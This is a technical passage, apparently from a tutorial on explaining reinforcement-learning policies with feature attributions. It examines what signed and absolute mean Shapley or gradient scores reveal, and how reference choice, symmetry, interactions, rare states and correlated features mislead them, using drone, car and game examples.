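1. The features in $S$ now come from $y$, and those outside $S$ come from $x$. Each set has turned into its complement.
2. Let $T$ contain every feature except $i$ and those in $S$. Revealing feature $i$ replaces its value from $x$ with its value from $y$, so the output moves from $q(T \cup \{i\})$ to $q(T)$.
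3. This is the step that the original sum contains for the set $T$, with the opposite sign.
4. $T$ has $d - |S| - 1$ members. Putting $d-k-1$ in place of $k$ only exchanges the two factorials in $w$, so $S$ and $T$ have equal weights.
5. As $S$ runs through all sets without $i$, so does $T$. Therefore $\phi_i(y; x) = -\phi_i(x; y)$.

If the explained states and the reference states come from the same distribution, every pair is equally likely in either order, and the average attribution over all pairs is zero. This holds for any policy, even if the features are dependent. When the same recorded states are used as both explained and reference states and the Shapley values are exact, every signed mean is exactly zero. With two separate random samples, each signed mean is close to zero.

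Integrated gradients averaged over many references, as in Expected Gradients, behaves the same way. Swapping the state and the reference doesn't change the gradients on the straight line between them, but it reverses the sign of the factor $s_i - s'_i$ and therefore of the score.

The straight line matters here because other paths give other attribution methods, as *Q-value Path Decomposition for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out. Suppose the path always changes feature 1 before feature 2. It then goes from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ through $(1,0)$, but returns through $(0,1)$. The gradients differ between the two routes, so the scores need not cancel.

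### What a non-zero bar measures

Averaging the efficiency condition over the explained states gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \text{signed mean}_i = \text{average output over explained states} - \text{average output over the reference}$$

The signed means therefore add up to the difference between two averages. If the explained states and the reference states come from the same distribution, that difference is zero, and so is each feature's share of it, by the swap argument. A non-zero bar therefore means that the two distributions differ or that the estimate contains error.

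For a linear policy with marginal filling-in, each share has a simple formula:

$$\text{signed mean}_i = w_i \,(\bar{s}_i - \bar{r}_i)$$

Here $\bar{s}_i$ is the feature's average over the explained states and $\bar{r}_i$ is its average over the reference. The sign of the weight $w_i$ gives the direction of influence. But the sign of the bar also depends on whether the feature is higher on average in the explained states or in the reference, which is the analyst's choice.

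The drone's thrust is $-2x + 0.5u - 4h$. Explaining its visited states against three different references gives:

| Reference | Height error $x$ | Payload $u$ | Obstacle flag $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visited states | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All zeros: level, unloaded, clear overhead | 0 | +0.25 | −0.04 |
| Level, loaded, obstacle overhead | 0 | −0.25 | +3.96 |

The thrust rule is the same in all three rows, but payload's bar is positive in the second row and negative in the third. An obstacle always lowers the thrust, but the obstacle flag has a large positive bar in the third row because 99% of the visited states have no obstacle and so have more thrust than the reference. The height error, which ranked first by absolute mean, is zero in all three rows.

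Something similar may have happened with the air compressors. In one test, Bezold and colleagues held demand constant and varied the pressure in waves, and report that pressure's attributions stayed positive throughout. In their scatter plots, only low pressures have clearly positive attributions. The simplest explanation is that the waves stayed below the reference's average pressure. A signed mean over this test would be positive, and someone reading it as a direction would conclude that higher pressure makes the controller pump more, whereas the scatter plots indicate that it pumps less.

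In a nonlinear policy, a feature's signed mean can be non-zero even when the reference is the average observation. For example, a car might brake harder the further it drifts from the centre of its lane, on either side. If its position is +1 or −1 equally often, its average position is 0, the centre. The car brakes harder at both positions than at the centre, so position has a positive attribution in every state and a positive signed mean. But moving right increases braking on one side of the lane and decreases it on the other, so braking has no overall tendency to rise or fall with position, despite the positive sign.

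Estimation error can also produce convincing bars. ASSUME's tutorial has 15 one-day episodes with hourly steps, which give at most 360 observations, and it randomly assigns 85% of them to the reference and explains the other 15%, or 54. The true signed means are therefore zero. For a linear policy, the random split alone would produce bars with a typical size of

$$\sigma \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{54} + \tfrac{1}{306}} \approx 0.15\,\sigma$$

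where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the feature's attributions. The absolute mean of a normally distributed feature is about $0.8\sigma$, so chance would give it a signed bar nearly a fifth as long, with a random sign. The most important features would tend to have the longest bars, which would make the chart look plausible. The tutorial avoids this problem by reading direction from a different kind of plot.

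Numerical approximation adds smaller errors. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), an early description of integrated gradients, approximates the integral by summing gradients at evenly spaced points, including the end of the path but not the start. Swapping the state and the reference changes which end is counted, so the two scores don't cancel exactly. The remaining error is inversely proportional to the number of points.

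The zero result can be used to check the software. If the same recorded states serve as both the explained set and the reference, the signed mean should be zero for every feature. Small nonzero means of random sign indicate sampling noise in the attributions, while a large one points to a systematic error, possibly from a setting such as SHAP's default limit of ten features.

### When the signed mean is informative

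Beechey and colleagues conclude that averages over the visited states provide no signal, but they leave open whether averages over other distributions would. The gap formula suggests three uses for the signed mean, and in each the explained states and the reference are deliberately different.

One option is to choose a fixed reference that describes a meaningful state. For the drone, all zeros describes level flight without a load or an obstacle. Payload's signed mean of +0.25 then means that carrying loads half the time adds 0.25 to the average thrust, compared with never carrying one. This could help estimate battery use. Bezold and colleagues normalised pressure around its target, so zero would be a natural reference for that feature too. But many training programs rescale every feature to have an average of zero, which makes an all-zero reference the average observation.

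The signed mean can also explain the policy's average action in a chosen subset of states, with all visited states as the reference. In the 1% of states with an obstacle overhead, the drone's average thrust is −3.75, compared with 0.21 overall. The signed means over this subset are 0 for height error, 0 for payload and −3.96 for the flag, so the flag accounts for the entire gap. In the other 99% of states, the flag's signed mean is +0.04. The flag's two averages must cancel when weighted by how often each group of states occurs.

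Sequeira and Gervasio find subsets worth explaining by computing measures such as the agent's confidence at every time step and selecting the steps where a measure is unusually high or low. In one case, a StarCraft agent's confidence about using its aircraft was normally high but dropped suddenly when they turned away from the main target to help ground units. They explain such moments one at a time, but they also found recurring patterns among moments of very low confidence. Signed means over a group of similar moments would summarise what sets the group apart.

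The signed mean can also compare two sets of conditions, such as training and deployment. If the drone moves to a tunnel with an obstacle overhead half the time, and the reference is still the original visited states, the flag's signed mean is −4 × (0.5 − 0.01) = −1.96. The additional obstacles lower the average thrust by 1.96, although the policy is the same. *Drift detection on feature attributions for monitoring visual reinforcement learning models* uses Expected Gradients to monitor agents in maritime port surveillance, with a background large enough to preserve the distribution of the training data. With that background, a signed mean that moves away from zero would indicate that the new images differ from the training images in a way that affects the output. A signed mean near zero would not rule out a change, since increases in some states can offset decreases in others.

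### Fixed actions and chosen actions

With discrete actions, there are two ways to average. One can explain the same action in every state, such as "turn right", or explain whichever action the agent chose. Beechey and colleagues' self-driving car shows the difference. After turning right at the first junction, it reaches a second one, where the sign shows "left" and "2 miles", and turns left. It visits both junctions equally often. Either feature is enough to identify the junction, so with conditional filling-in the direction and the distance get equal scores:

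| Junction | Each feature's score for "turn right" | Each feature's score for the chosen action |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 10 miles | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Left, 2 miles | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| **Signed mean** | 0 | +0.25 |

The average for the fixed action is zero, as the proposition requires. *Explainable AI for UAV Mobility Management* (2025) studies an agent that decides when a drone should switch between mobile-network cells. It explains each action separately and takes its reference from the simulation, so signed means over states from the same simulation should also be close to zero for every action.

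The average for the chosen action is positive, which means that knowing the direction or the distance makes the car's actual choice more probable on average. It does not mean that either feature favours turning right, because the average covers the car's choices whichever way it turned.

In fact, with conditional filling-in the chosen-action average can never be negative. Let $\mu_S(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ when only the features in $S$ are known. Averaged over the visited states and the actions that the agent takes in them, the probability of the chosen action is

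$$\sum_a \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mu_S(a)^2\bigr]$$

One factor of $\mu_S(a)$ is the probability given to the action, and the other is how often the agent takes it in states that share these feature values. The two factors are equal, so their product is a square. Learning the value of another feature splits each group of states, which can raise the average of these squares but never lower it. For example, if a group with a probability of 0.5 splits into two halves with probabilities of 1 and 0, the average square rises from 0.25 to 0.5. Every feature therefore adds zero or more, whether it makes the action more or less likely.

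The size of the chosen-action average is more useful than its sign. In the four-square grid it is 0.5 for the square's number and 0.25 for its colour, which is lower because green does not distinguish square 3 from square 4. Beechey and colleagues suggest a related average within a single state, weighting each action by its probability, but say its interpretation is unclear. Averaging it over the visited states as well gives the chosen-action average, which measures how much a feature helps to predict what the agent does and is therefore a measure of importance, like the absolute mean.

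### Better measures of direction

To find a direction, one has to compare a feature's attributions with its values. The simplest way is to fit a straight line through the points $(s_{n,i}, \phi_i(s_n))$ and take its slope:

$$\text{slope}_i = \frac{\sum_n (s_{n,i} - \bar{s}_i)\,\phi_i(s_n)}{\sum_n (s_{n,i} - \bar{s}_i)^2}$$

For the drone, the slopes are −2, +0.5 and −4, which are the weights in the thrust rule. They are the same for all three references above because, for a linear policy, changing the reference adds the same constant to all of a feature's attributions, which shifts the line up or down without changing its slope.

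A slope depends on the feature's units, so comparing features requires multiplying each slope by its feature's standard deviation. For the drone's features, this gives −2, +0.25 and about −0.4. The flag's slope may be unreliable, because a sample of 1,000 states would contain only about ten with an obstacle. If a feature never varies, its slope is undefined, and attributions cannot show the direction of its effect.

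Rank correlation is an alternative when the relationship is curved. It is the correlation between the ranks of the feature's values and the ranks of its attributions. It is +1 if the attribution always rises with the feature and −1 if it always falls, even if most of the change happens near a threshold. It does not measure the size of the attributions. Payload would get +1 even if its weight were 0.0005, so a rank correlation should be reported with an absolute mean.

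Both measures depend to some extent on the reference when features interact. If a policy outputs $x_1 x_2$ and the features are independent, the slope for $x_1$ is the average of $x_2$'s mean over the explained states and its mean over the reference. If both means are 0.5, the slope is +0.5, but if the reference mean is −1 instead, the slope is −0.25. Correlated features can also give a slope the wrong sign.

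For a neural network, one can also average the signed gradients, which requires no reference. Bezold and colleagues recommend gradient scores for identifying directional dependencies, but they averaged absolute gradients, which do not show direction. They also ran a more direct test, in which they fixed the pressure at five levels between 7.9 and 8.3 bar, raised the forecast demand from zero to three times the capacity of the largest compressor, and recorded the controller's output. At the lower pressures, the output rose with the forecast, smoothly with one compressor and in jumps with three. Such a sweep shows the direction without attributions, but only for the chosen values of the other features.

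Plots preserve more information than any single number. A beeswarm plot, which the SHAP software calls a summary plot, has one row per feature and one dot per explained state. The dot's horizontal position is the attribution, and its colour is the feature's value, usually from blue for low to red for high. Red dots on the right and blue dots on the left mean that higher values raise the output. The drone's height error would have a red cluster at −2 and a blue cluster at +2, showing that higher values lower the output even though the signed mean is zero.

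Sequeira and Gervasio used a plot of this kind to show that the StarCraft agent's estimate of its return was higher when its own forces were healthier and the enemy's were weaker. They trained a second model to predict the agent's estimates from 529 readable features and explained that model, so the directions apply to the predicted return, not the agent's actions.

A dependence plot shows a feature's value on the horizontal axis and its attribution on the vertical axis. *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation* (2020) presents such plots for 2,858 time steps from 20 drone flights. For the turning command, the attribution of the angle error rose with the error, while the attribution of the angular speed fell as that speed increased. One would expect this from a well-damped controller, which turns the drone harder when it points further from the goal and eases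 off when it is already turning fast.

Dependence plots also show shapes that a slope would miss. In Bezold and colleagues' plots, pressure and forecast demand follow nearly straight lines in opposite directions, while the attributions of the compressor levels form a weak arch that peaks at a load of around 0.4. A line fitted to an arch can be almost flat, which would make the compressor levels appear to have no effect. If the dots at one feature value are widely spread, the feature's effect also depends on the other features, and even the correct average slope may not describe that effect in any particular state.

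## What averaging over states hides

An average gives each feature one number for all states, even if its effect varies between states. Opposite effects can cancel, a large effect in a few states can shrink to almost nothing, and changes over an episode or training can disappear.

### The ratio of the two means

A feature's signed mean can never exceed its absolute mean in size, because positive and negative scores partly cancel in the one and never in the other. Dividing the signed mean by the absolute mean therefore gives a ratio between −1 and 1:

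$$c_i = \frac{\text{signed mean}_i}{\text{absolute mean}_i} = \frac{P_i - N_i}{P_i + N_i}$$

Here $P_i$ is the total of the feature's positive attributions over the explained states, and $N_i$ is the total size of its negative ones. A ratio of 0.6 means that positive attributions make up 80% of the combined total. The two means together allow these inferences:

| Absolute mean | Signed mean | What follows |
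|---|---|---|
| Large | Nearly as large | The feature nearly always moves the output to the same side of the reference |
| Large | Near zero | The feature moves the output both ways, by about the same total amount |
| Small | Nearly as large | The push is one-sided, and either weak everywhere or strong in a few states |
| Small | Much smaller still | The typical effect is small, but strong effects in rare states remain possible |
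| Small | Large | Impossible, so the two numbers must come from different data or contain a mistake |

The ratio depends on the size of the attributions, so it doesn't show how many states have a positive score. A feature that scores +1 in 90% of the states and −9 in the other 10% has a ratio of 0, although its score is usually positive. The share of states with a positive score is therefore worth reporting too.

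If the visited states are also the reference, every ratio is zero and uninformative. With any other reference, the sign of the ratio depends on which reference is chosen, as does the sign of the signed mean. For example, payload's ratio is +1 when the reference is all zeros and −1 when it is a loaded drone. Even a ratio of 1 therefore does not show that raising the feature raises the output.

### Mirror images in balancing and steering

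Balancing and steering tasks tend to produce ratios near zero even with a fixed reference. In CartPole, a standard test task, a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. If the pole leans the opposite way, the cart should move the opposite way too. *Expert-Guided Symmetry Detection in Markov Decision Processes* (2021) formalizes this symmetry by saying that changing the sign of every number in the state, and of the action, gives another valid step of the same system. A policy that has learned the symmetry satisfies $f(-s) = -f(s)$.

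The attributions then have the same symmetry. Suppose unknown features are set to zero, their values when the cart is at rest in the centre with the pole upright. Whichever features are known, the filled-in version of $-s$ is the mirror image of the filled-in version of $s$, so the policy's output has the opposite sign. Every marginal contribution therefore changes sign, and $\phi_i(-s) = -\phi_i(s)$. If the agent visits mirror-image states equally often, every feature's signed mean is zero.

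The signed mean can also hide the importance of features that stay the same under reflection. *Reflex* (2026), which uses reflection symmetry in training, splits states and actions into components because physical quantities change differently under reflection. For example, a car's sideways drift changes sign, but its forward speed does not. The correct steering angle changes sign, so all attributions for steering do too, including those of speed. Even if a policy steered much more gently at high speed, speed would have a signed mean attribution of zero for steering. Braking is the same in both mirror images, so attributions for braking don't cancel in this way.

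A clearly non-zero signed mean in a symmetric task is worth investigating. *Expert-Guided Symmetry Detection in Markov Decision Processes* describes a hypothetical data set in which the cart is mostly to the right of centre, and predicts that a policy trained on it would perform poorly on the left. One can feed the network each recorded state and its mirror image and compare the outputs to find out whether the policy is lopsided or just the sample of states.

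### A direction that depends on another feature

Suppose a car has to swing its nose to the right ($x = +1$) or to the left ($x = -1$), and is driving forwards ($m = +1$) or in reverse ($m = -1$). In reverse it has to turn the wheel the opposite way, so its policy is

$$\text{action} = x \cdot m$$

Suppose the two features are independent and each takes its values equally often, with the visited states as the reference. The expected action is 0 when only one feature is known and $xm$ when both are known, so each feature's attribution is half the action, $\phi_x = \phi_m = \tfrac{1}{2}xm$.

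Both absolute means are 0.5 and both signed means are 0. The slope, which gave the right direction for the drone, is also 0 here, because $\phi_x$ rises with $x$ when the car drives forwards and falls with $x$ in reverse. Zero is correct, since $x$ has no single direction of effect. But someone who saw only the slopes might conclude that the car ignores both features, when they completely determine what it does.

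A slope can also be zero when the output contains $x^2$ and $x$ is symmetric around zero. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) use this example in *φ-Table* to prove that importance and direction are separate quantities. A dependence plot distinguishes this case from the car example. For $x^2$ the dots form a single U-shaped curve, whereas for the car there are dots at both +0.5 and −0.5 for each value of $x$.

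Kim and colleagues suggest fitting a linear regression to the model's output and showing each feature's coefficient beside its absolute mean. They also report how uncertain the coefficients are, how much they change when the data are resampled, and what share of the output's variation the regression explains. For the car, that share is zero, which would warn readers not to rely on the coefficients.

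Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, show the same problem in a trained model. In their simulated data, the outcome rises by 6 per unit of $x_2$ if $x_3$ is at least zero, and falls by 6 per unit otherwise. They trained a random forest on 1,000 data points and plotted its average prediction against $x_2$, which gave an almost flat curve. When they instead drew one curve for each data point, changing only $x_2$, some curves rose and others fell.

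The same plot works for a policy. It has one curve for each of a few hundred recorded states, showing the action as one feature varies over its range.

### Cancellation inside one attribution

Opposite effects can also cancel before anyone takes an average. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, use the function

$$f = x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$$

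Assume that the features are independent and average zero. Revealing $x_1$ first adds $x_1$ to the expected output, and revealing it second adds $x_1 + 2x_1x_2$. Its attribution is the average of the two:

$$\phi_1 = x_1 + x_1x_2 = x_1(1 + x_2)$$

At $x_2 = -1$, the attribution of $x_1$ is zero for every value of $x_1$, because the feature's own effect, $x_1$, and its half of the interaction, $-x_1$, cancel. Yet the output there is $-1 - x_1$, which falls by 1 whenever $x_1$ rises by 1. The attribution of $x_2$ equals the entire output, including the part that varies with $x_1$.

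Taking the absolute value of $\phi_1$ cannot undo this cancellation, because it happens before the absolute value is taken. If both features are +1 or −1 equally often, $\phi_1$ has size 2 in half of the states and 0 in the other half, so its absolute mean is 1. Hiabu and colleagues propose taking the absolute values of the feature's own effect and of its share of each interaction separately before adding them, which gives 2 in every state.

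They also suggest reporting each feature's own effect separately from its interactions. For the test function $x_1 + x_3 + x_2x_3 - 2x_2x_3x_4$, $x_1$ and $x_3$ tie for the highest absolute mean. The separate values show that $x_1$ acts only on its own, $x_2$ and $x_4$ act only through interactions, and $x_3$ does both.

The drawback is the number of parts, since every set of features can have its own interaction. Hiabu and colleagues can calculate all of them for models made of shallow decision trees, but a neural-network policy for the simulated ant has about 134 million possible sets. Limiting the analysis to pairs reduces this to 351 interactions but misses any that involve three or more features. A check that takes less computation is to change the feature in a few states where it scores zero and see whether the action changes.

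### Large effects in rare states

The drone's obstacle flag ranks last by absolute mean, at 0.08, but when the flag is on, its attribution is −3.96, the largest in magnitude of any feature in any state. If obstacles are present in a fraction $p$ of the visited states, the flag's absolute mean is $8p(1-p)$, and its attribution when on is $-4(1-p)$. So as obstacles become rarer, the flag's absolute mean falls towards zero while its attribution in states with obstacles grows slightly in magnitude.

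*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) recommended beeswarm plots because a single number conflates the size of an effect with how common it is. But according to the documentation of SHAP's *beeswarm plot*, the plot by default orders features by absolute mean, which gives less emphasis to rare, large effects, and displays only ten features. In a task with 27 features, it could leave out a feature like the obstacle flag. The documentation suggests ordering by the largest absolute value instead.

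A maximum depends on a single state, though, and tends to grow with the number of states in the sample. A high quantile is more stable. The 99.5th percentile, for example, is the size that only 0.5% of a feature's attributions exceed. For the drone, the alternatives are:

| Feature | Absolute mean | 95th percentile | 99.5th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height error | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
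| Payload | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Obstacle flag | 0.08 | 0.04 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

The 95th percentile makes the flag look even less important than the mean does, because obstacles occur in only 1% of the states. A quantile reveals an effect only if the effect is more common than the tail above the quantile. In a sample of 1,000 states, only about five lie above the 99.5th percentile, so estimating it takes a larger sample than estimating the mean.

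No summary can make up for states missing from the sample. Among 120 independently drawn states, there is a 30% chance that none has an obstacle. Because obstacles last for several time steps, a sample of consecutive states from a few episodes would miss them even more often. If the recordings are long, one can explain every state with an obstacle and a random sample of the others, and weight the two groups by their true frequencies.

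Another option is to score a feature only where it is active. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) does this for models that score chatbots' answers. It reports an absolute mean, a correlation for direction, and the harmonic mean of the feature's rank among all features in the cases where it is active. The harmonic mean favours high ranks, so a feature that ranks first once and ninth once gets 1.8 instead of the ordinary average of 5. The drone's flag would get a 1, because it outranks the other features whenever there is an obstacle. This works for flags, but a joint angle or a speed is always "active" unless someone chooses a threshold.

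### States where mistakes are costly

Frequency is also a poor guide to importance when some states are more dangerous than others. Engelhardt and colleagues found that hiding certain low-ranked features made their simulated robots fall over. *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (2026) identifies dangerous states, which it calls critical, as those where a small disturbance to the action can greatly worsen the outcome. To measure this, it trains a second network to choose the most damaging disturbance within fixed limits, then compares the expected outcome with and without that disturbance.

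Such a score could serve as a weight in the absolute mean. If the drone's obstacle states counted 100 times as much as the others, the flag would score 2.01 and height error 2, so the flag would narrowly rank first. The weight of 100 is arbitrary, though, and whoever sets the weights largely decides the ranking. Averaging critical and non-critical states separately avoids having to choose a weight.

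*Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) separates critical from non-critical states for a simulated taxi. In the 22 critical states, the top features concerned the passenger's destination and whether the passenger was on board. In the other 184, they were the destination and the taxi's x-coordinate. An average over all 206 states would draw 89% of its weight from the non-critical ones. The importance measure was how central each input is in a graph of neurons that are active together, so the difference in top features may not carry over to Shapley values.

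### Phases of an episode

A plot of attributions over time keeps their order, which an average discards. Engelhardt and colleagues plotted attributions for their simulated swimmer over about 70 time steps, or roughly two swimming strokes. For one of the two rotors, the attribution of the tip's sideways velocity was strongly positive until about step 10, then fell steeply to strongly negative values, and rose steeply again around step 25.

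Engelhardt and colleagues warn against concluding that the velocity's role changed at step 10, because the rotor's torque itself jumped then. Since the attributions must add up to the torque minus its average, a feature with a large share of the total has to jump as well. They conclude that the velocity made a large contribution throughout, always with the same sign as the torque. Similarly, when the hovering drone drifts from slightly too high to slightly too low, the attribution of height error jumps from −2 to +2, although the thrust rule stays the same.

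Multiplying each attribution by the sign of the difference between the action and its average removes these jumps. The result is positive when the feature pushed the action in the direction it moved from its average, and negative when the feature pushed it the other way. Dividing by the difference instead would give a percentage share, but the shares become very large whenever the action is close to its average.

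Some changes in feature importance over an episode are real. Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, trained an agent to fly an aircraft around a circular no-fly zone and tracked the gradients of its highest Q-value over one 315-step episode. The gradients for the zone's coordinates peaked between steps 150 and 200, when the aircraft passed the zone, and the distance to the target dominated afterwards. Passing the zone took about a sixth of the episode, so an average over the whole flight would mostly describe the other phases.

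Mehmeti and colleagues interpret the peak as heightened awareness of the zone. That is doubtful, because the zone was at the same place throughout. If visited states were the reference, the zone's coordinates would have Shapley values of exactly zero, like any feature that never varies. The gradient instead measures how the network would respond if the zone moved, a situation it was never trained on. The agent could avoid the zone using only the aircraft's own position.

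### Averages for each phase or region

Where one average is misleading, a separate average for each phase of the task may work better. Sometimes the phases are obvious, such as descent and touchdown for the lunar lander. Two of the lander's features are flags that show whether each leg is touching the ground, and both are 0 during the descent. Qian and colleagues rank vertical velocity first, but they pool all visited states, so their ranking doesn't show which features matter once a leg has touched down.

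Software can also look for phases. Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, did this for a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah:

1. They recorded 5,000 states from five episodes and placed them on a two-dimensional map on which similar states lie close together.
2. They grouped the states on the map into clusters, trying every number of clusters from 2 to 20.
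3. They kept the number for which the current cluster best predicted the next one, which was ten.
4. For each cluster, they fitted a simple model that predicts each action as a sum of separate curves, one per feature, and ranked the features by the size of their contributions.

The clusters followed one another in a roughly regular cycle, as expected of a running gait. But the analyst has to choose the map, the clustering method and the range of cluster numbers. With only one cluster, the current cluster would always predict the next perfectly, so the criterion in step 3 is useful only because the range starts at 2. The rankings describe the fitted models, which contain no interactions, rather than the policy itself. With 17 features, 6 actions and 10 phases, there are also 1,020 scores to read instead of 102.

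Other methods divide states by their feature values, which makes the groups easier to describe. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) looks for regions where features interact as little as possible. For the car, it should find the split between driving forwards and reversing. *Effector* (2024) is a Python package that draws a separate curve for each region. Its heterogeneity score measures how much individual effects differ from the average curve, so users can see which features need splitting.

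Regional averages depend on the choice of reference. If the car's reference contains all visited states, then $\phi_x = \tfrac{1}{2}x$ among the forward-driving states, and the slope is 0.5. If the reference contains only forward-driving states, then $\phi_x = x$ and the slope is 1, which matches how strongly the car responds to $x$ when driving forwards. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* recalculates the Shapley values within each region, which gives the slope of 1.

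*VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) criticises SHAP for the same dependence on data from outside the group of interest. Its method fills in unknown features with small random changes around the state it explains, and scores each feature by how much knowing it reduces the variance of the output. This keeps the explanation local, but the scores no longer show whether a feature raises or lowers the output. In a linear model with independent changes, each score is minus the squared weight times the variance of the changes, so positive and negative weights of the same size get the same score if their features vary equally.

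A regional reference also gives the direction of travel, $m$, a score of zero in both of the car's regions, because $m$ is constant within each one. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, use this property. Their algorithm first groups states by the action the policy takes. It then repeatedly splits the group with the highest remaining importance score along its most important feature, until every feature scores low in every group. The features that define the splits are among the most important in the policy, yet they score zero inside the final groups. Any chart of regional averages therefore needs to list the features that separate the regions.

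The choice of splitting feature can be ambiguous. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) points out that if two features are strongly correlated, an algorithm may split on either one. The regions would be nearly the same, but their labels would suggest different explanations.

### Stages of training

A policy also changes as it learns, so computing attributions at many points during training can help show when it came to rely on a feature. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) did this for the objects in a game, using "attention" to mean an object's share of the contributions to the network's output. They mainly used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs.

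Beylier and colleagues used the same set of inputs at every point in training. Otherwise, a score could change just because the agent had started to visit different states, as height error's score did for the drone that held its height better. They also tried collecting new inputs at each point and got similar results, but that may not hold in other tasks. Every image in the fixed set had to show all the objects without overlap, so the scores exclude moments such as when the ball is off the screen.

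In Breakout, a player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Early in training, agents trained with four different algorithms shifted their attention from the bricks and the score display to the ball and the paddle, before their results improved much. Later, agents trained with DQN and a variant of it gave about 60% of their attention to the bricks, while agents trained with A2C and PPO gave about 20%.

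Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN agents and their variant lost almost all their reward, while the other agents were hardly affected. Changing the score display and a wall made no measurable difference to any of the agents. These results are stronger evidence than attributions alone, because the agents' behaviour changed as the attributions suggested.

Rewards also affected the timing of attention. In one task, a simulated arm had to reach for a joystick and then use it to park a toy car. Attention to the arm's joints and muscles rose first, while the reward depended mostly on reaching the joystick. Attention to the visual input rose later, when the reward came to depend on parking. In several versions of Pong, agents began to attend to their own paddle only late in training, at about the time their results improved.

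An average over all of training would mix these stages and describe none of the policies that existed along the way.

### Choosing states to fit the question

Averaging over visited states shows what drives the policy's actions in ordinary operation. Other states are better for answering other questions. For example, Bezold and colleagues deliberately varied the pressure or the demand, so good control of the pressure couldn't lower pressure's importance score. But such tests don't show how often the tested conditions occur.

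To study failures, one can compare the last few seconds before each crash with ordinary flight. With all visited states as the reference, the signed means show which features account for the unusual actions before a crash. They do not show that those actions caused the crash, since the drone may have been responding correctly when it was already too late to recover. A good policy may also fail too rarely to provide enough data.

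A deployed agent can encounter states it never saw in training. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022) argues that recordings from the training environment often reveal little about how an agent behaves under new conditions. Its method trains a separate exploratory policy to move from familiar states to a more varied set, then lets the original agent take over. Unlike randomly generated states, every starting point is one the environment can actually produce. The method shows people videos of what happens next, but the same recordings could also supply states for attribution.

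If new conditions differ only in how often familiar situations occur, the overall absolute mean can be recalculated without computing new attributions. With a fixed reference, it is the average of the absolute means in each group of states, weighted by how often each group occurs. The drone's flag has an absolute mean of 3.96 in states with an obstacle and 0.04 in the others. At a site with obstacles 20% of the time, its overall absolute mean would be 0.2 × 3.96 + 0.8 × 0.04, or about 0.82, moving it from last place to second. Publishing each group's mean and frequency lets readers redo this calculation for their own conditions.

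## Correlated features and impossible states

Attributions averaged over recorded states also depend on the policy's outputs for unrecorded states. To score a feature, SHAP combines the values of two recorded states and runs the policy on the mixture. The agent could encounter that mixture in operation if the features are independent, but if they are dependent, the mixture may be impossible, such as a lunar lander with a leg on the ground while it is high above the surface. The network was not trained to respond sensibly to impossible states, but its outputs for them still count towards the score.

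### Marginal and conditional filling-in

Let $x$ be the state to explain, $S$ the set of known features, $\bar S$ all the others, and $X$ a random visited state. The two ways to define the policy's output on partial information are

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

The conditional version averages only over visited states that match $x$ in the known features, so it never produces an impossible state.

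Beechey and colleagues mainly use the conditional version. They support this choice by proving that, among all policies that observe only the features in $S$, $v_{\text{cond}}$ gives the one whose action probabilities are closest to the original policy's, in mean squared error over the visited states. They reject training a new policy for each set of features because that would solve a different learning problem, and the result might not resemble the original agent. They also reject marking missing features with a special value, because that value would have no learned meaning for a network trained without it.

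The conditional version is harder to compute because visited states with continuous features rarely match exactly. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* trains another network to predict the original policy's output when the hidden features are replaced with a value outside their normal range. States that look alike after this replacement can have different outputs, so the best possible prediction is the average of those outputs, which is $v_{\text{cond}}$. Any error in this network carries over into the scores. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) also describes the conditional method's disadvantage as being difficult to estimate.

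### Two sensors that always agree

Suppose an agent has two sensors whose readings, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are either both +1 or both −1, equally often. One policy outputs $-2x_1$ and ignores sensor 2, while another outputs $10x_1 - 12x_2$. Since $x_1 = x_2$ in every reachable state, both policies output −2 when the sensors read +1 and +2 when they read −1, so nobody could tell them apart by watching the agent.

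With marginal filling-in, each sensor's attribution is its weight times its reading, as for any linear policy whose features average zero. With conditional filling-in, either sensor's reading is enough to determine the output. Whichever sensor is added first moves the expected output from 0 to $-2x_1$, and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each an attribution of $-x_1$.

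| Policy | Filling-in | Absolute mean of $x_1$, $x_2$ | Slope of $x_1$, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-2x_1$ | Marginal | 2, 0 | −2, 0 |
| $-2x_1$ | Conditional | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| $10x_1 - 12x_2$ | Marginal | 10, 12 | +10, −12 |
| $10x_1 - 12x_2$ | Conditional | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |

In the third row, $x_1$ has a positive slope, but the action falls whenever $x_1$ rises because $x_2$ rises with it. The scores of 10 and 12 are several times larger than any output in operation. They come from mixtures such as (+1, −1), where this policy outputs 22.

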